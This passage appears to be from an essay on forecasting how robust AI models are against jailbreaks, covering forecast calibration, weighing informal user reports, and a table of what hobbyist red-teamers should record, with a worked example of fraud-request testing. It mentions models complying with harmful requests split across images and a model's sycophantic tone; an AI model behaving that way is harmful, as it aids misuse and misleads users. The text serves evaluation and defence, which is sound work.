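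Most people make their forecast ranges too narrow. Steinhardt and a group of AI experts had almost the same median forecast for MATH scores in 2024, at about 80%. He gave a 5% chance to a score above 97.5%, while the experts gave a 5% chance to a score above 95%. A year later, the Metaculus forecast gave about a 7% chance to a score above 97.5% and 15% to a score above 95%, so his range looked better. He credits his practice at calibration, which means matching stated probabilities to how often things happen. He also suspects that experts forecast better when they write down numbers and can win a little money than when they share opinions in casual conversation.

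Informal reports should change such a forecast only slightly. One favourable impression might raise the probability that a new version is more robust from 50% to about 62%, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the success rate is 2% or 3%, and even less about the version after that.

The reports can be more useful for choosing what to test. OpenAI's in-house experts felt that something was off about GPT-4o's tone, which was a good reason to build a test for sycophancy before the launch. If several users mention that a new model complies with harmful requests when part of the request is in an image, researchers should test that kind of request first.

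Forecasters might also ask an AI system for a prediction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones. Many useful questions about robustness are conditional, such as how easy a model will be to jailbreak if its developer relaxes a classifier. Almost no forecasts about robustness have been resolved, so it would be hard to check how well an AI system answers such questions.

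### What testers should record

Hobbyists could make their reports much more valuable without doing many more tests, simply by recording a few details:

| What to record | Why a forecaster needs it |
|---|---|
| Date, exact model name, app or direct connection, and settings | A company can change the product without renaming the model |
| Subject of the requests, and how the tester chose them | Robustness varies widely between subjects |
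| Every attempt, including failures | One success in five tries means something very different from one in 500 |
| Time spent and the tester's experience | An expert's ten minutes may be a novice's week |
| Whether each attack was public, adapted or new | Developers may have blocked the public ones |
| The definition of success, with full replies saved | Other people can score the replies again |
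| Results for the old version on the same day | Memory is a poor substitute |

Testers can publish all the counts without publishing a dangerous jailbreak, which they can report privately to the developer. A good report can be short. For example, suppose an experienced tester sends 30 requests for help with fraud to the old and new versions of a model on the same afternoon, allowing up to five rewrites of each. Nine requests get usable help from the old version and three from the new one. Seven requests work only on the old version, one only on the new version, and two on both.

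If the two versions were equally robust, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would happen about 7% of the time. This is modest evidence of improvement against one person's attacks on one subject. Another tester could add to this evidence by repeating the comparison, as long as the company still offered the old version.
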